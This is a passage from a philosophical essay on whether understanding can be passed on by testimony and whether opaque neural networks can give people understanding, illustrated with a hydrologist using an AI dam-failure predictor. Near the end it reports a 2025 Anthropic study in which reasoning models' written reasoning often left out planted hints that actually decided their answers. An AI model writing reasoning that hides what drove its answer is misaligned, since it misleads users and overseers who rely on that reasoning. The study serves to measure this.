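The hydrologist might reply that a human expert's reasons never did her much good. She could question a dam engineer for an hour, and on Hardwig's own account she would still have to let the engineer decide whether her objections were sound. If the engineer and the AI system have equally good records on dams like hers, it is hard to see why a single answer from either should give her better grounds than one from the other. But other engineers can read the first engineer's calculations, find that he assumed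 clay where there is sand, and correct him before the flood. To check the system, they can solve the problem themselves and compare answers, or wait for more floods. This supports Ortmann where tests are plentiful and resemble the case at hand, and Duede where they are few or unlike it. Dam failures are rare, so the hydrologist has more reason to worry than a biologist who can compare a system's predictions with the measured shapes of many proteins.

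Accountability is easier to restore. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters 2024) replies to Koskinen that people can hold developers responsible for what their systems do, even when the systems are opaque. It adds that some uncertainty is inevitable even in science done entirely by humans, because anyone who generalizes from observations may be wrong. Others disagree about whether people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson 2025) defends Baron's view that they can if they have a sound inductive basis, against Fan's view that opacity rules this out. The hydrologist does not need to settle this dispute if she knows whether the system's record covers dams like hers.

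Hardwig's claim that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence raises a harder problem. The testers have evidence that the system is usually right, but by Hardwig's standard that is evidence about the source, not the dam. If nobody has examined the dam's soil, nobody in the chain has the evidence he requires. To say that the hydrologist knows the section will fail, one has to relax Hardwig's requirement and let a source's reliability count as evidence for what it reports. This isn't a large concession, since people ordinarily do the same with thermometers, and did so long before they had a theory of heat.

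Saying that only the community knows helps less here than it did with the physics paper. The members of that team each had part of the evidence, so the team as a whole could be said to have all of it. No one has the considerations on which an opaque network's answer depends, however large the community. Zakharova accepts this and still counts AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge, because they are trustworthy and scientists have integrated them into their collective work. But a community can know in this sense without understanding what it knows, whereas Hardwig's alternative would have saved the idea that a knower must understand what it knows.

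### Depending on others in order to understand

If people can depend on others for knowledge, perhaps they can depend on them for understanding in the same way. Pritchard and others deny this, because they regard understanding as an achievement of the person who understands. In *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, Malfatti (2021) argues that dependence takes three forms, all of which apply to understanding as well as to knowledge.

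A traveller at an airport might hear from a stranger that her flight has changed gates, and then check the screen. Without the stranger she would probably have missed the flight, but once she has seen the screen, her knowledge rests on her own evidence. Similarly, one person can prompt another's understanding without supplying any of it. According to one story, Werner Heisenberg saw a man pass under a series of streetlamps at night, vanishing between them, and it occurred to Heisenberg that an electron might really be nowhere between its interactions.

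In another example, Sherlock Holmes infers from a dead woman's damp coat and dry umbrella that she has come from Cardiff, and explains his reasoning to Watson. Watson then has the reasons and no longer needs Holmes, but he could not have found them alone. Malfatti argues that a guide can give a learner understanding in the same way, by connecting a puzzling fact to what she already believes, helping her interpret a theory, or showing her why a rival theory fails. In such cases, most of the credit for the understanding belongs to the guide.

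The last kind of dependence continues for as long as the person has the knowledge. A theatregoer behind a pillar learns from her neighbour that Othello has just killed Desdemona, and her only reason for believing it is that the neighbour said so. To show that understanding can depend on someone in this way, Malfatti imagines a woman strangled in a locked apartment. Holmes works out that an escaped orangutan climbed in through the window. Watson follows the theory and sees how it accounts for everything at the scene, but he has not considered any other explanation and relies on Holmes's judgement that this one is the best. Malfatti thinks Watson understands the death, though less well than Holmes does. Some critics would require Watson to compare the alternatives himself. She replies that people can grasp Einstein's theory of gravity without knowing which rival theories he ruled out, and we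 would not say that they therefore don't understand gravity at all.

The reply is persuasive, and it fits the hydrologist who follows the explanation about sand. She sees how seepage would bring the section down, but she relies on the system for the judgement that seepage, rather than water spilling over the top, is the real danger. It is less clear whether she depends on the system as Watson depends on Holmes. Malfatti defines Watson's kind of dependence as a relation to another subject who has the understanding, or essential parts of it, so a system that understands nothing would not qualify. The hydrologist could still rely on the system's record, as she does for the bare answer.

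If Malfatti is right, the hydrologist can hand over less than it may seem. Malfatti says that Watson must understand the theory about the orangutan himself, but can leave Holmes to find it and defend it against its rivals. There is no such work to divide if Holmes says only that the woman is dead, or if an AI system says only that the section will fail. Whether telling can ever pass on the understanding itself is a further dispute. The hydrologist can still know that the section will fail by relying on the bare answer, provided that the system's record is good and covers dams like hers. A better record would give her more confidence in the answer, but she would know no more about the sand.

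## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

In Malfatti's variation on a story by Edgar Allan Poe, Holmes tells Watson that an orangutan killed the woman, but Watson still has to follow the theory himself before he understands her death. Pessimists about testimony conclude from such cases that people cannot pass on understanding by telling, as they can with knowledge. Linda Zagzebski stated the thesis in 2008: "Knowledge can be acquired by testimony, whereas understanding cannot be." She thinks a good teacher can at most arrange things so that a student may come to understand too. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, calls pessimism the standard view in social epistemology, but optimists reject it.

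As Hazlett points out, both sides of this debate accept that a person can come to know a fact because someone told her, and they disagree about whether she can gain understanding the same way. Pessimists, who say she can't, must show more than that the hearer has to do some work, because she may have to work for knowledge too. They can also accept that some knowledge can't be passed on by telling, such as knowledge of how tobacco smells. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, argue that a speaker can transmit understanding, but under conditions that differ significantly from those for knowledge. A pessimist could accept much of that, so the dispute is partly about how similar the two ways of learning from a speaker must be to count as the same.

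### Five arguments for pessimism

Hazlett reconstructs and rejects five arguments for pessimism, the view that nobody can pass on understanding by testimony. Each depends on the assumption that ordinary knowledge of facts lacks whatever feature is supposed to set understanding apart.

Pritchard's idea that understanding is a cognitive achievement leads to this argument:

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
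2. Nothing that a person gains by testimony is an intellectual achievement.

Hazlett challenges premise 1 with an example in which you come home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling a scrap of it. You understand at once why the pillow is in that state, without overcoming any obstacle. He challenges premise 2 by noting that learning a fact from someone can be hard. The hearer needs the right concepts, and she must work out what the speaker means and judge whether he is reliable and sincere. A pessimist could make the meaning of "achievement" stricter or looser, but it must cover all understanding and no knowledge from testimony. A meaning loose enough to cover understanding what happened to the pillow will probably also cover a layperson's struggle to learn what a specialist thinks.

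Pritchard uses "achievement" strictly, to mean a success that comes from ability and either overcomes a significant obstacle or takes significant skill. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, replies with Pritchard's own example of Tiger Woods easily sinking a long putt. The putt is still an achievement because Woods worked for years to acquire the skill. Similarly, a dam engineer who hears "seepage under that section" and immediately sees how it will fail is using skills she worked for earlier. So even if understanding must be an achievement in Pritchard's sense, an expert can gain it easily from a few words.

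The feeling of things falling into place suggests another argument:

1. Understanding requires a sense of understanding.
2. Nobody can pass on a feeling by testimony.

Hazlett does not dispute premise 2, but he says that the conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Knowing a fact requires having the concepts involved. A speaker can't give a hearer those concepts by stating the fact, but he can still pass the fact on to a hearer who has them. Premise 1 is also doubtful. Suppose your car lurches and strains as you pull out of your driveway, until you realize with a jolt that the parking brake is on. You feel the jolt because you have understood, so the feeling is a result of understanding and not part of it. In easy cases like the pillow, there may be no such feeling.

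Pessimists also appeal to abilities like those on Hills's list:

1. Understanding consists, at least partly, in intellectual abilities.
2. Nobody can pass on an ability by testimony.

Hazlett objects to premise 1, much as a defender of Sliwa would, by arguing that a person can explain climate change because she understands it, so the ability is a consequence of understanding. But people often come to understand something by trying to explain it, which seems to put the explaining first. Hazlett answers with the example of a hotel guest who gropes for the light switch in a dark room. When she finds it, she learns where it is, and only then does she have the ability to find it. In the same way, someone may hit on an explanation, thereby understand, and only then be able to explain. This account works well for someone who stumbles on an explanation, but it is less convincing for someone who works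 one out step by step, because she seems to be using the abilities in question all along.

Swimming and cycling support Premise 2, since hardly anyone learns them from a textbook. Hills thinks the abilities involved in understanding also come from practice. Hazlett's counterexample is the chef Jacques Pépin's test for how well meat is cooked. When the index finger lightly touches the thumb, the muscle below the thumb feels as firm as rare meat when pressed. Adding the middle finger gives medium rare, the ring finger medium, and the little finger well done. A cook who hears this can test a steak correctly the first time.

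Hills could say that the cook could already compare things by touch and learned only a new use for that skill. J. Adam Carter and Ted Poston give the same reply to a similar case, in which an expert fisherman learns a new knot from a friend's instructions. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, finds the reply unpersuasive. A novice who follows a recipe and produces a passable chicken tikka masala did not know how to make it beforehand, unless knowing how to follow directions counts as knowing how to cook. Grimm is right that the novice has learned something new, though she could not have learned it without the abilities she already had.

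The oldest of the arguments goes back to Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, a jury relies on hearsay about something that only an eyewitness could know. Its verdict is true, but the jurors lack *episteme*, or understanding. The passage suggests two premises:

1. Understanding requires acquaintance, or first-hand contact, with the thing understood.
2. Nobody can become acquainted with something by hearing about it.

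Hazlett accepts premise 2, that telling cannot give someone acquaintance with a thing, since hearing stories about Jack Kennedy is not the same as having met him. But premise 1, that understanding requires acquaintance, is too strong. Parents can understand why there are no ice cream bars left without having seen the children take them, and it is not clear what it would mean to be acquainted with natural selection. A weaker version holds that only first-hand contact can give a person adequate grounds for understanding, but the parents have adequate grounds because they can infer the best explanation. There may be things that nobody can understand without seeing them, but this does not distinguish understanding from knowledge, because there are also facts that nobody would reasonably believe without seeing the evidence.

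Zagzebski herself supplies the material for the last argument, because she thinks that what a person understands is a structure of relations, which she may picture as a map or a diagram:

1. Understanding is not directed at propositions, that is, at the kind of thing that is true or false.
2. Testimony conveys only propositions.

Premise 1 is most plausible for large subjects. For a small one, such as why the pillow is in tatters, it seems enough to have the true thought that the dog chewed it. Hazlett also suspects that Zagzebski is thinking of sentences, but people know many truths that they cannot put into sentences. He knows exactly where Traverse City is, but to show where, he has to point to a spot on his hand, because the lower part of Michigan is shaped like a mitten. If he can know a plain fact in this way, then maps and diagrams do not show that understanding is something other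 than knowledge. He thinks premise 2 relies on an overly simple model of testimony, in which a speaker states something and the hearer believes it.

### Telling that and explaining why

People also use words to tell stories, show each other how someone danced, and explain things. Explanations often involve comparisons, and the listener can ask questions. Hazlett mentions Alfred Hitchcock's account of suspense, which compares two bombs under a table. One explodes and merely surprises the audience, while the other does not explode. Hazlett also borrows an example from Adam Green, in which a father refuses to say whether his daughter is an introvert or an extrovert. Instead, he says that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting. This gives a listener a better understanding of her than either word would.

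A pessimist may reply that a speaker who explains something is no longer giving testimony. Hazlett therefore proposes three marks of taking something on another's word. The hearer would stop accepting what she was told if she stopped finding the speaker credible, she may refer anyone who asks for further evidence to the speaker, and she may blame the speaker if what she was told is wrong. He argues that understanding gained from an explanation sometimes has all three marks.

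The hydrologist who follows the explanation about sand fits this description only in part. If she learned that the system often misreads survey data, she would no longer be sure that there was sand under the section, or that she understood why it would fail. But she would still see how water running through a layer of fine sand could hollow out a channel. Her belief that the sand is there depends on the system, but her grasp of how the sand matters depends on it much less. She needs both to understand why this section will fail, so each side can find some support in her case. The mark about blame also fits awkwardly, since she might blame the company that sold the system but could hardly blame the program.

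Grimm compares passing on knowledge and understanding to handing over a corkscrew. If he gives you a box of parts, you would hardly say that he has given you a corkscrew. Pessimists think that telling hands over knowledge whole but understanding only in parts, which the listener must assemble. Grimm used to agree that nobody can see a connection for someone else, and he still thinks that no amount of coaxing can guarantee that the other person sees it. But he now argues that all testimony requires some assembly. If Carlo tells Robin that phonemes can take variant allophones, Robin comes to know this only if she has learned enough linguistics to follow him.

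In some cases, by contrast, the hearer has very little to piece together. Grimm was waiting at Paddington Station when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross, and that a bus was waiting upstairs. He thinks that everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late and how to get to King's Cross. The same is true when someone explains why she is late by saying only "Traffic", or when a diner learns that a dish is spicy because the cook used jalapeños. Grimm answers the objection that this is hardly any understanding by saying that a person who passes on a mild case of flu has still passed on the flu. The passengers could now rule out a strike, a terrorist incident and faulty equipment.

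Boyd explains that such cases are easy because the new information fits into connections the listener already grasps. His main example comes from baseball, where a pitcher sometimes deliberately throws four balls wide of the batter, who may then walk to first base. A listener who knows the game and is told that this batter is very good and the next one is poor will see at once why the pitcher did it. What is easy depends on the listener. An experienced boxer may need only one sentence about countering a left-hander's left instead of a right-hander's right, while a beginner would need practice. Boyd concedes that when something is hard for a particular listener, testimony may only prepare her to understand it.

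The optimists have so far shown that knowledge and understanding both require a prepared listener, but not that they require the same thing of her. Burnyeat describes a schoolboy who accepts, on good authority, that certain statements prove a theorem but does not see how they do so. The boy has taken in each sentence and trusts his teacher, which is enough for him to know that the theorem is true and that these statements prove it. But seeing how they prove it, Burnyeat writes, "is something one can only do for oneself." Grimm himself allows that the work differs in kind, since for knowledge the hearer has to recover what the speaker means and for understanding she has to piece the connections together.

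Malfatti (2019) explains the difference in *On Understanding and Testimony*. She thinks that to understand an event is to fit it into what one already believes, so that one could have expected it, it contradicts nothing else one believes, and it connects with other things one knows about the subject. A student who wonders why the French beheaded Louis XVI might learn from her teacher that a court condemned him to death. This is true, and she believes it, but if she also believes that an absolute monarch stands above the law, she may end up more puzzled than before. She can learn about the trial without changing her other beliefs, but she can understand the execution only by revising some of them. This asymmetry explains why true explanations often fail. Malfatti still thinks testimony is useful, because a speaker who knows what the student believes can help her find the mistake.

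Longer teaching leaves time for such repairs. Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, takes understanding to be systematic knowledge of how things depend on one another. Since people can pass on knowledge by testimony, he sees no reason why a series of history lectures, a kind of extended testimony, should not pass on understanding. He agrees with pessimists that the best teaching does more than this. Students in a chemistry course run experiments mainly to learn how to run them, since they could read the results in a book. On this view, the hydrologist could gain understanding from the system and still be unable to find out for herself why the next dam is in danger.

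### Both sides at the dam

Both sides agree that the hydrologist gains almost nothing from the long explanation of the failure that she cannot follow. Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers imagine an angel who appears to Isaac Newton in a dream and tells him that gravity is not a force but an effect of curved space-time. Newton believes the angel, but he lacks the mathematics to know what space-time is, so he can do nothing with the information. The hydrologist with several hundred pages of equations is in the same position. A pessimist can say that she received an accurate explanation and still did not understand the failure. An optimist can answer that she did not gain most of the knowledge in the explanation either.

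Both sides agree that she understands once she has the explanation about sand, but they disagree about who deserves the credit. Optimists say the system's explanation gave her the understanding, while pessimists say it gave her the materials and she saw the connections herself. This disagreement matters to the theory of testimony but makes little difference to her or to anyone building such a system, since both sides would advise the builder to find out what she already knows and explain the failure in those terms.

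When the system names the cause, the optimists disagree about more than credit. "Seepage" differs from Grimm's one-word answer, "Traffic", because his listener knows how traffic makes people late, whereas the hydrologist doesn't know how seepage brings down a dam. Grimm's jalapeño example is closer, because he allows that the diner may have no idea how jalapeños make food hot. He would presumably say that the hydrologist understands a little. On Boyd's argument she understands less, because the connection would be easy for a dam engineer to grasp but is not easy for her. Their disagreement depends on how little can count as understanding.

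Both optimists and pessimists about testimony offer almost no support for the idea that an answer without an explanation can pass on understanding. Grimm's examples of understanding all supply a cause or a reason, as does Boyd's baseball example. Hazlett's case for optimism depends on the difference between stating that something is so and explaining why. So optimism about testimony does not show that people can come to understand things through a system that supplies only conclusions.

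There are two limited exceptions. A dam engineer who knows the site might hear that the section will fail and work out why, though the system would then only have prompted her. A bare answer to one question can also be the explanation that another question needs. "She got the job!" states a fact, and it explains why someone is happy. If the hydrologist had been wondering why the dam's operators were emptying the reservoir, learning that a section was about to fail would have explained it, but she would still not understand why the section was about to fail.

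### Whether the source must understand

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that a speaker can sometimes give others an understanding that she lacks herself. Malfatti adapts Jennifer Lackey's case of a teacher who conveys knowledge of evolution without believing in it. In the new version, a teacher named Lilith denies that people are warming the planet but thinks it is her duty to teach what most scientists believe. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and explains clearly how greenhouse gases raise temperatures. She can also apply the theory, for example by telling her students on a trip to the Alps that a glacier will be gone in about a hundred years unless emissions fall.

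Malfatti says that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she thinks the theory is false. Her students trust her, so they believe the theory as well as understand it. Her teaching therefore gives them an understanding of why temperatures are rising that she doesn't have herself.

One objection is that Lilith only passes on what climate scientists already understand. Malfatti answers by extending the story. Lilith's sister, who studies animal behaviour in India, tells her that rats are multiplying in the south of the country, a problem scientists have ignored. Lilith reasons that, if the theory is true, heat and water shortages may have killed off the cats that hunted the rats. If she is right, the students she explains this to in class are the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

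This doesn't fully settle the matter for AI, because Malfatti requires the speaker to understand the theory. Lilith meets that requirement, but an AI system that understands nothing would not. Malfatti mentions in a note that a hearer who already partly understands a subject can learn more about it from a speaker who doesn't understand it, provided that the speaker's information is good. That would cover a dam engineer who reads "seepage", but not the hydrologist, who knows little about soils. Malfatti asks how someone like her could succeed, other than by luck, with a source that doesn't understand the subject.

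Whether AI models understand anything is disputed, partly because philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Current models can explain things in different words and draw conclusions about similar cases. If understanding is a set of abilities like those on Hills's list, then models understand to the extent that they have those abilities, and the remaining disagreement is about how well they handle unfamiliar cases. If Hazlett is right that the abilities merely result from understanding, they are evidence of it, and a sceptic can attribute a model's abilities to the many human explanations in its training data. Anyone who thinks understanding requires conscious feeling or first-hand contact with the world will be even more doubtful. And if what Lilith lacks is belief, we also need to know whether models believe anything, which is no easier to settle than whether they understand.

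The hydrologist may not need to settle this dispute. She needs an explanation that is true, that she can follow, and that she did not get by luck. A source that understands dams would meet the last condition, but so could a source whose explanations were reliably true for some other reason. People learn from books, which understand nothing, though they usually rely on an author who did understand.

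It is harder, however, to show that a system's explanations are reliable than that its answers are. If the section fails in the next flood, anyone can see that the prediction was correct, but not that seepage was the cause. Engineers would have to dig into the breach and look for the sand, or lower the reservoir beforehand and check whether the flow under the section weakened as the explanation implies. A system could be right 97% of the time about which sections fail and much less often about why, and a record of floods and failures would not show this.

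## Opacity, and whether it prevents understanding of the world

Another way to check a system's explanations is to examine how it reaches its answers, but nobody can fully do that with a large neural network. Some philosophers conclude that such a network cannot help anyone understand why things happen. Others think that people can use a model to understand the world without understanding how the model works.

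### Kinds of opacity

The usual definition of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who studied computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it, which roughly means every element that bears on whether to believe the result. A process can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another, and can stop being opaque over time. A spreadsheet that the hydrologist inherits from a colleague may be opaque to her until she has read the formulas. Time, training or access can remove this sort of opacity.

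Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of its relevant elements. Large neural networks seem to qualify, as do computer proofs too long for any mathematician to read. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher notes that some networks have hundreds of billions of connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A person reading one weight per second without a break would need more than 3,000 years to read the first hundred billion.

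Whether this opacity is permanent depends on which elements are relevant. People know why a kettle boils without following each molecule. If researchers found a short and accurate description of what a network does, most of the weights might not matter. We can conclude from the 3,000-year figure only that nobody can remove the opacity by reading the weights.

Such a description is hard to find. An engineer's simulation of a dam has a variable for the water pressure in the soil, so she can look up the pressure at any point. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* explains that machine learning models contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. Training adjusts the weights automatically, and it is very difficult to tell afterwards which patterns the model uses.

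In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Suppose the hydrologist's system is a neural network that turns survey data into a warning.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. The hydrologist would have some of it if she knew that the network gives a warning whenever an old dam has needed many repairs.
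- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm. The network's engineers can read the lines that multiply inputs by weights and correct the weights after an error. But no line corresponds to a learned rule about repairs, which is spread over a great many weights.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware and data. An engineer would have some of it if she discovered that this warning arose because somebody had entered a depth in feet instead of metres.

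Creel thinks people should look for whichever form of transparency is most useful for their task. Run transparency would help the hydrologist dismiss a false alarm. If she wants to know whether the network detects anything that makes dams fail, she needs functional transparency, which users of neural networks usually lack.

### Sullivan's argument from link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a person can use a model to understand something else without first understanding the model. She begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. There are two types of coin, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. After several rounds the board is segregated, although no coin needs a majority of its own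 type to stay put.

Programmers have since written many versions of the model, and someone who uses it to think about segregation need not know which programming language they chose. But even if she knew everything about the model, she would not know why real cities are segregated without evidence that people move house because of such preferences. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty". When Schelling introduced his model, link uncertainty was high, and the model gave only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how segregation could come about. Tests many years later gave limited evidence that individual preferences are among the actual causes.

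Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

1. Researchers at Mount Sinai trained a network called Deep Patient on the medical records of some 700,000 people, to predict which of 78 conditions a patient would develop. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that it had been relying on how often doctors ordered tests, and diabetes tests are too routine to be informative.
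2. Another network classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and its developers claimed that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already knew a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer.
3. The last network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Shown a gay and a straight person, with five pictures of each, it picked out the gay one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth.

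Sullivan thinks the mole network gives people the most understanding of its subject and the face network the least. Link uncertainty can explain this difference, but opacity cannot, because all three networks are equally opaque.

Sullivan concedes that people could not use Schelling's model to explain segregation if all they knew was that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out. She thinks we know more than this about neural networks, because we know how developers train and test them and can roughly identify which features a network relies on. Her argument does not apply to the hydrologist who gets only the answer, because the hydrologist knows much less.

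Sullivan's comparison also hides an advantage of Schelling's model, which is that its mechanism can be stated in a sentence, so social scientists can investigate whether people behave that way. It is less clear what they should test if the mechanism is spread over millions of weights. Doctors can test whether the mole network's classifications are right, but they mostly understood the link between a mole's appearance and cancer before they had the network.

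### The reply of Räz and Beisbart

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that people's poor understanding of neural networks limits what they can understand by using them. They point out that Sullivan's three cases could show that link uncertainty matters without showing that opacity is unimportant.

Räz and Beisbart also reject one of Sullivan's comparisons. A climate model may need factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and a program can compute them by more than one method. Sullivan says a climate scientist does not need to know which method the program uses. Räz and Beisbart reply that the scientist can ignore the method because she already knows what a factorial is. Nobody knows in the same way what function a trained network computes. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white. There are 2<sup>784</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>236</sup>,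 with no short rule for telling which are sevens.

Sullivan had appealed to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's classification. Such a map can reveal that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But each map describes the network's behaviour only for a single image and slight variations of it, and some widely used methods of producing the maps have failed basic tests of whether the map depends on what the network has learned. Räz and Beisbart accept that the maps can reveal that a network is flawed, but deny that a reassuring map shows that a network is sound.

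Their main argument is that understanding why something happens requires something close to a correct explanation, and that a network can predict well for the wrong reasons. Unless researchers know why a network predicts well, they cannot tell whether it relies on what explains the phenomenon or on something that merely accompanies it. Computer scientists can't yet fully explain why networks predict well. In one experiment, they shuffled the labels on a set of training images so that there was no real pattern to learn, and the networks memorized the shuffled labels anyway. The same kinds of network do well on new images when trained on the correct labels, so they must then be doing more than memorizing. Theory at the time did not explain what made the difference, and later work has explained it only in part.

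Räz and Beisbart concede that a network can improve someone's understanding of a whole subject by suggesting hypotheses and revealing correlations, but they deny that it gives much understanding of why a particular thing happens. Their concession is compatible with much of Sullivan's position, since she also says that most such models provide only how-possibly explanations until further research reduces link uncertainty.

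Sullivan mentions their disagreement only in passing in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, but she begins to answer it in later papers. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), she replies to two other critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, by separating an algorithm's goal from the way it achieves that goal. Users must know the goal, but which other details they need depends on what they want to understand. In her view, a model helps people understand the world by prompting an explanation rather than providing one by itself, and people must then support that explanation with evidence from outside the model.

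Both sides can cite a well-known case in which a neural network accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die but classified patients with asthma as low risk. They were at low risk only because of how hospitals already treated them, so a doctor who used the predictions to decide whom to treat could have sent home the people who most needed care. Sullivan attributes the failure to the link between the model and the doctors' question, because the data showed risk under existing treatment and the doctors wanted to know who needed treatment. Räz and Beisbart use a hospital admission system of this kind as an example of success for the wrong reasons, which people can miss if they don't know what the system relies on.

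The way the researchers caught the error does not fully support either side. They had trained a second system on the same records to produce readable rules, and one of these was that asthma lowers the risk of death. They needed some transparency to find the rule and medical knowledge to see that it was absurd as a guide to treatment. Räz and Beisbart seem right that link uncertainty and understanding the model are not independent, since people often discover that the link is bad by finding out what the model relies on.

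Sullivan has moved some way towards this position in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. She argues that when errors would do more harm, people need both more evidence from outside the model and more transparency about how it works. They must check that the model really relies on the features they think it does. She returns to the face network, where saliency maps showed that superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle had a large influence. A failing dam can drown people, so by this standard the hydrologist should want to know more about her system than she would about one that reads handwritten numbers.

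There is still disagreement over what sort of thing a trained network is. Sullivan compares it to a toy model like Schelling's, which is useful despite being unlike any real city. She adds that opacity may start to matter when nobody knows how to translate facts about the network into claims about the world. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without describing what produces it. If Jensen is right, a network that predicts dam failures is more like a tide table than a theory of tides, so someone could rely on it for years without learning why dams fail.

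### Understanding as skill with a tool

Sullivan, Räz and Beisbart mostly ask whether a network can help people explain things. Michael Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025) is instead about pragmatic understanding, the kind a good pianist has of the piano. On Stuart's account, a person has this kind of understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve her goals, and deserves credit for gaining those skills.

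Stuart ties understanding to skills rather than abilities in general because some abilities take no learning. Anyone with good eyesight can see the shapes on an X-ray, but a radiologist has learned through practice to pick out a tumour. She understands X-rays to some extent even if she can't explain her method. Similarly, scientists who learn to build or use an AI model gain skills with the model first, and then with whatever they use it to study. Stuart grants that the model is opaque to the human mind, but denies that this stops people from gaining this kind of understanding. People can even learn skills by studying how opaque game programs play.

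Suppose the hydrologist uses her system for ten years. She learns which surveys it needs and which sorts of dam it gets wrong, and she gets good at asking it to compare repairs. When an operator asks whether lowering the reservoir by three metres would save a section, she can ask the system and know how far to rely on its answer. Stuart would say that she has pragmatic understanding of the system and, derivatively, of the dams. She could have all this without knowing that water can carry sand out from under an embankment. This is consistent with Stuart's claims, which are only that pragmatic understanding can be the basis for explanatory understanding and that in many cases it is required.

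Stuart also denies that current or near-future AI models have pragmatic understanding. To deserve credit for a skill, an agent must be aware of what it is doing and control it. He accepts, without arguing for it at length, what he describes as the majority view among philosophers of AI, that algorithms don't meet these conditions. He concludes that they can't have explanatory understanding either, at least where it depends on skills of this kind.

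This conclusion depends mostly on the requirement of credit, which is open to doubt. Suppose the hydrologist has a stroke and, by some freak of nature, wakes up with all the skills of an experienced dam engineer. She did nothing to earn them, so on Stuart's account she lacks pragmatic understanding of dams. Yet she could diagnose the section, explain the danger to the mayor and design the repair, and few people would deny that she understood what she was doing. If credit is not necessary, Stuart needs some other reason to deny that AI models understand. His claim about human users doesn't depend on the credit requirement, because they do have to work for their skills.

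### A true explanation and a faithful one

Many AI systems now explain their answers, but these explanations may not remove the opacity, because an explanation can be about the dam rather than the system. The hydrologist may want to know what will happen in the ground to make the section fail, or what the system's prediction of failure depended on. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its answer.

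An explanation can be true of the dam without being faithful to how the system reached its warning. The system might base the warning on the dam's age and history of repairs, and then produce the story about sand, which could still be true. Conversely, a faithful report that the dam is old and has needed many repairs would not tell her why the section will fail, because age and repairs don't carry sand away.

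One way to explain a network's output is to build a simpler model that imitates the network. LIME, for example, fits a linear equation to the network's behaviour in a limited range of cases and uses the equation to identify which features mattered most. Critics object that the result is a rationalization, because the equation works differently from the network and sometimes gives different predictions. Fleisher replies that scientists often learn a great deal from idealized models that misrepresent their subjects. This is a good answer to the claim that such methods can never help, though somebody still has to check how closely a given equation imitates the network. The reply also defends only explanations of the network, and even an equation that matched the network perfectly would be no better as a guide to dams than the network is.

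A language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary words, which looks more like a direct account of how it reached its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether such reasoning reveals what an answer depended on. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. One of the six kinds of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option. If a model chose the suggested option only when given the hint, the hint had probably changed its answer. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

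Both are reasoning models from early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The hints were also artificial, and the researchers could score the reasoning only because they had planted them. But the experiment shows that a model can write relevant and plausible reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer. Suppose the hydrologist mentions in her question that the dam's operators are worried about the eastern section. The system might name that section because of her remark, then justify the choice with several paragraphs about sand. She would mistake its answer for independent support for the operators' hunch.

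When an AI system predicts that a section of a dam will fail, a person who wants to understand why needs an explanation that is true of the dam. The explanation does not have to describe how the system reached its prediction. If engineers drill into the section and their findings confirm the explanation, and she follows it, she understands the failure, however the system came up with it.

Before anyone drills, a faithful explanation of how the system reached its answer would help her decide what to believe. The system's 97% record is evidence that whatever process produced its answers is reliable. If that process used the dam's age and repairs, the record gives her reason to expect a failure but no reason to believe the story about the sand. If it used signs of sand and seepage, the record gives the story some support, though not proof, because those signs might be proxies for something else.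 A faithful explanation could also show her that the record doesn't apply to this dam, for example because the repairs had nothing to do with the embankment.

It is hard to establish that an explanation is faithful to the model, and there may be no time to try before a flood. The hydrologist can warn the towns based on the model's track record alone, because a false alarm does less harm than a flood without warning. But the owners should have somebody drill to check for the sand before they pay for a wall through it.

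## Results that are verified but not understood

The hydrologist cannot be sure of the explanation about the sand until somebody drills. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step without a physical test. If they have checked every step and still don't know why the result is true, doubt about the result is not the problem. Mathematics is therefore the clearest test of whether people can be certain of something that nobody understands.

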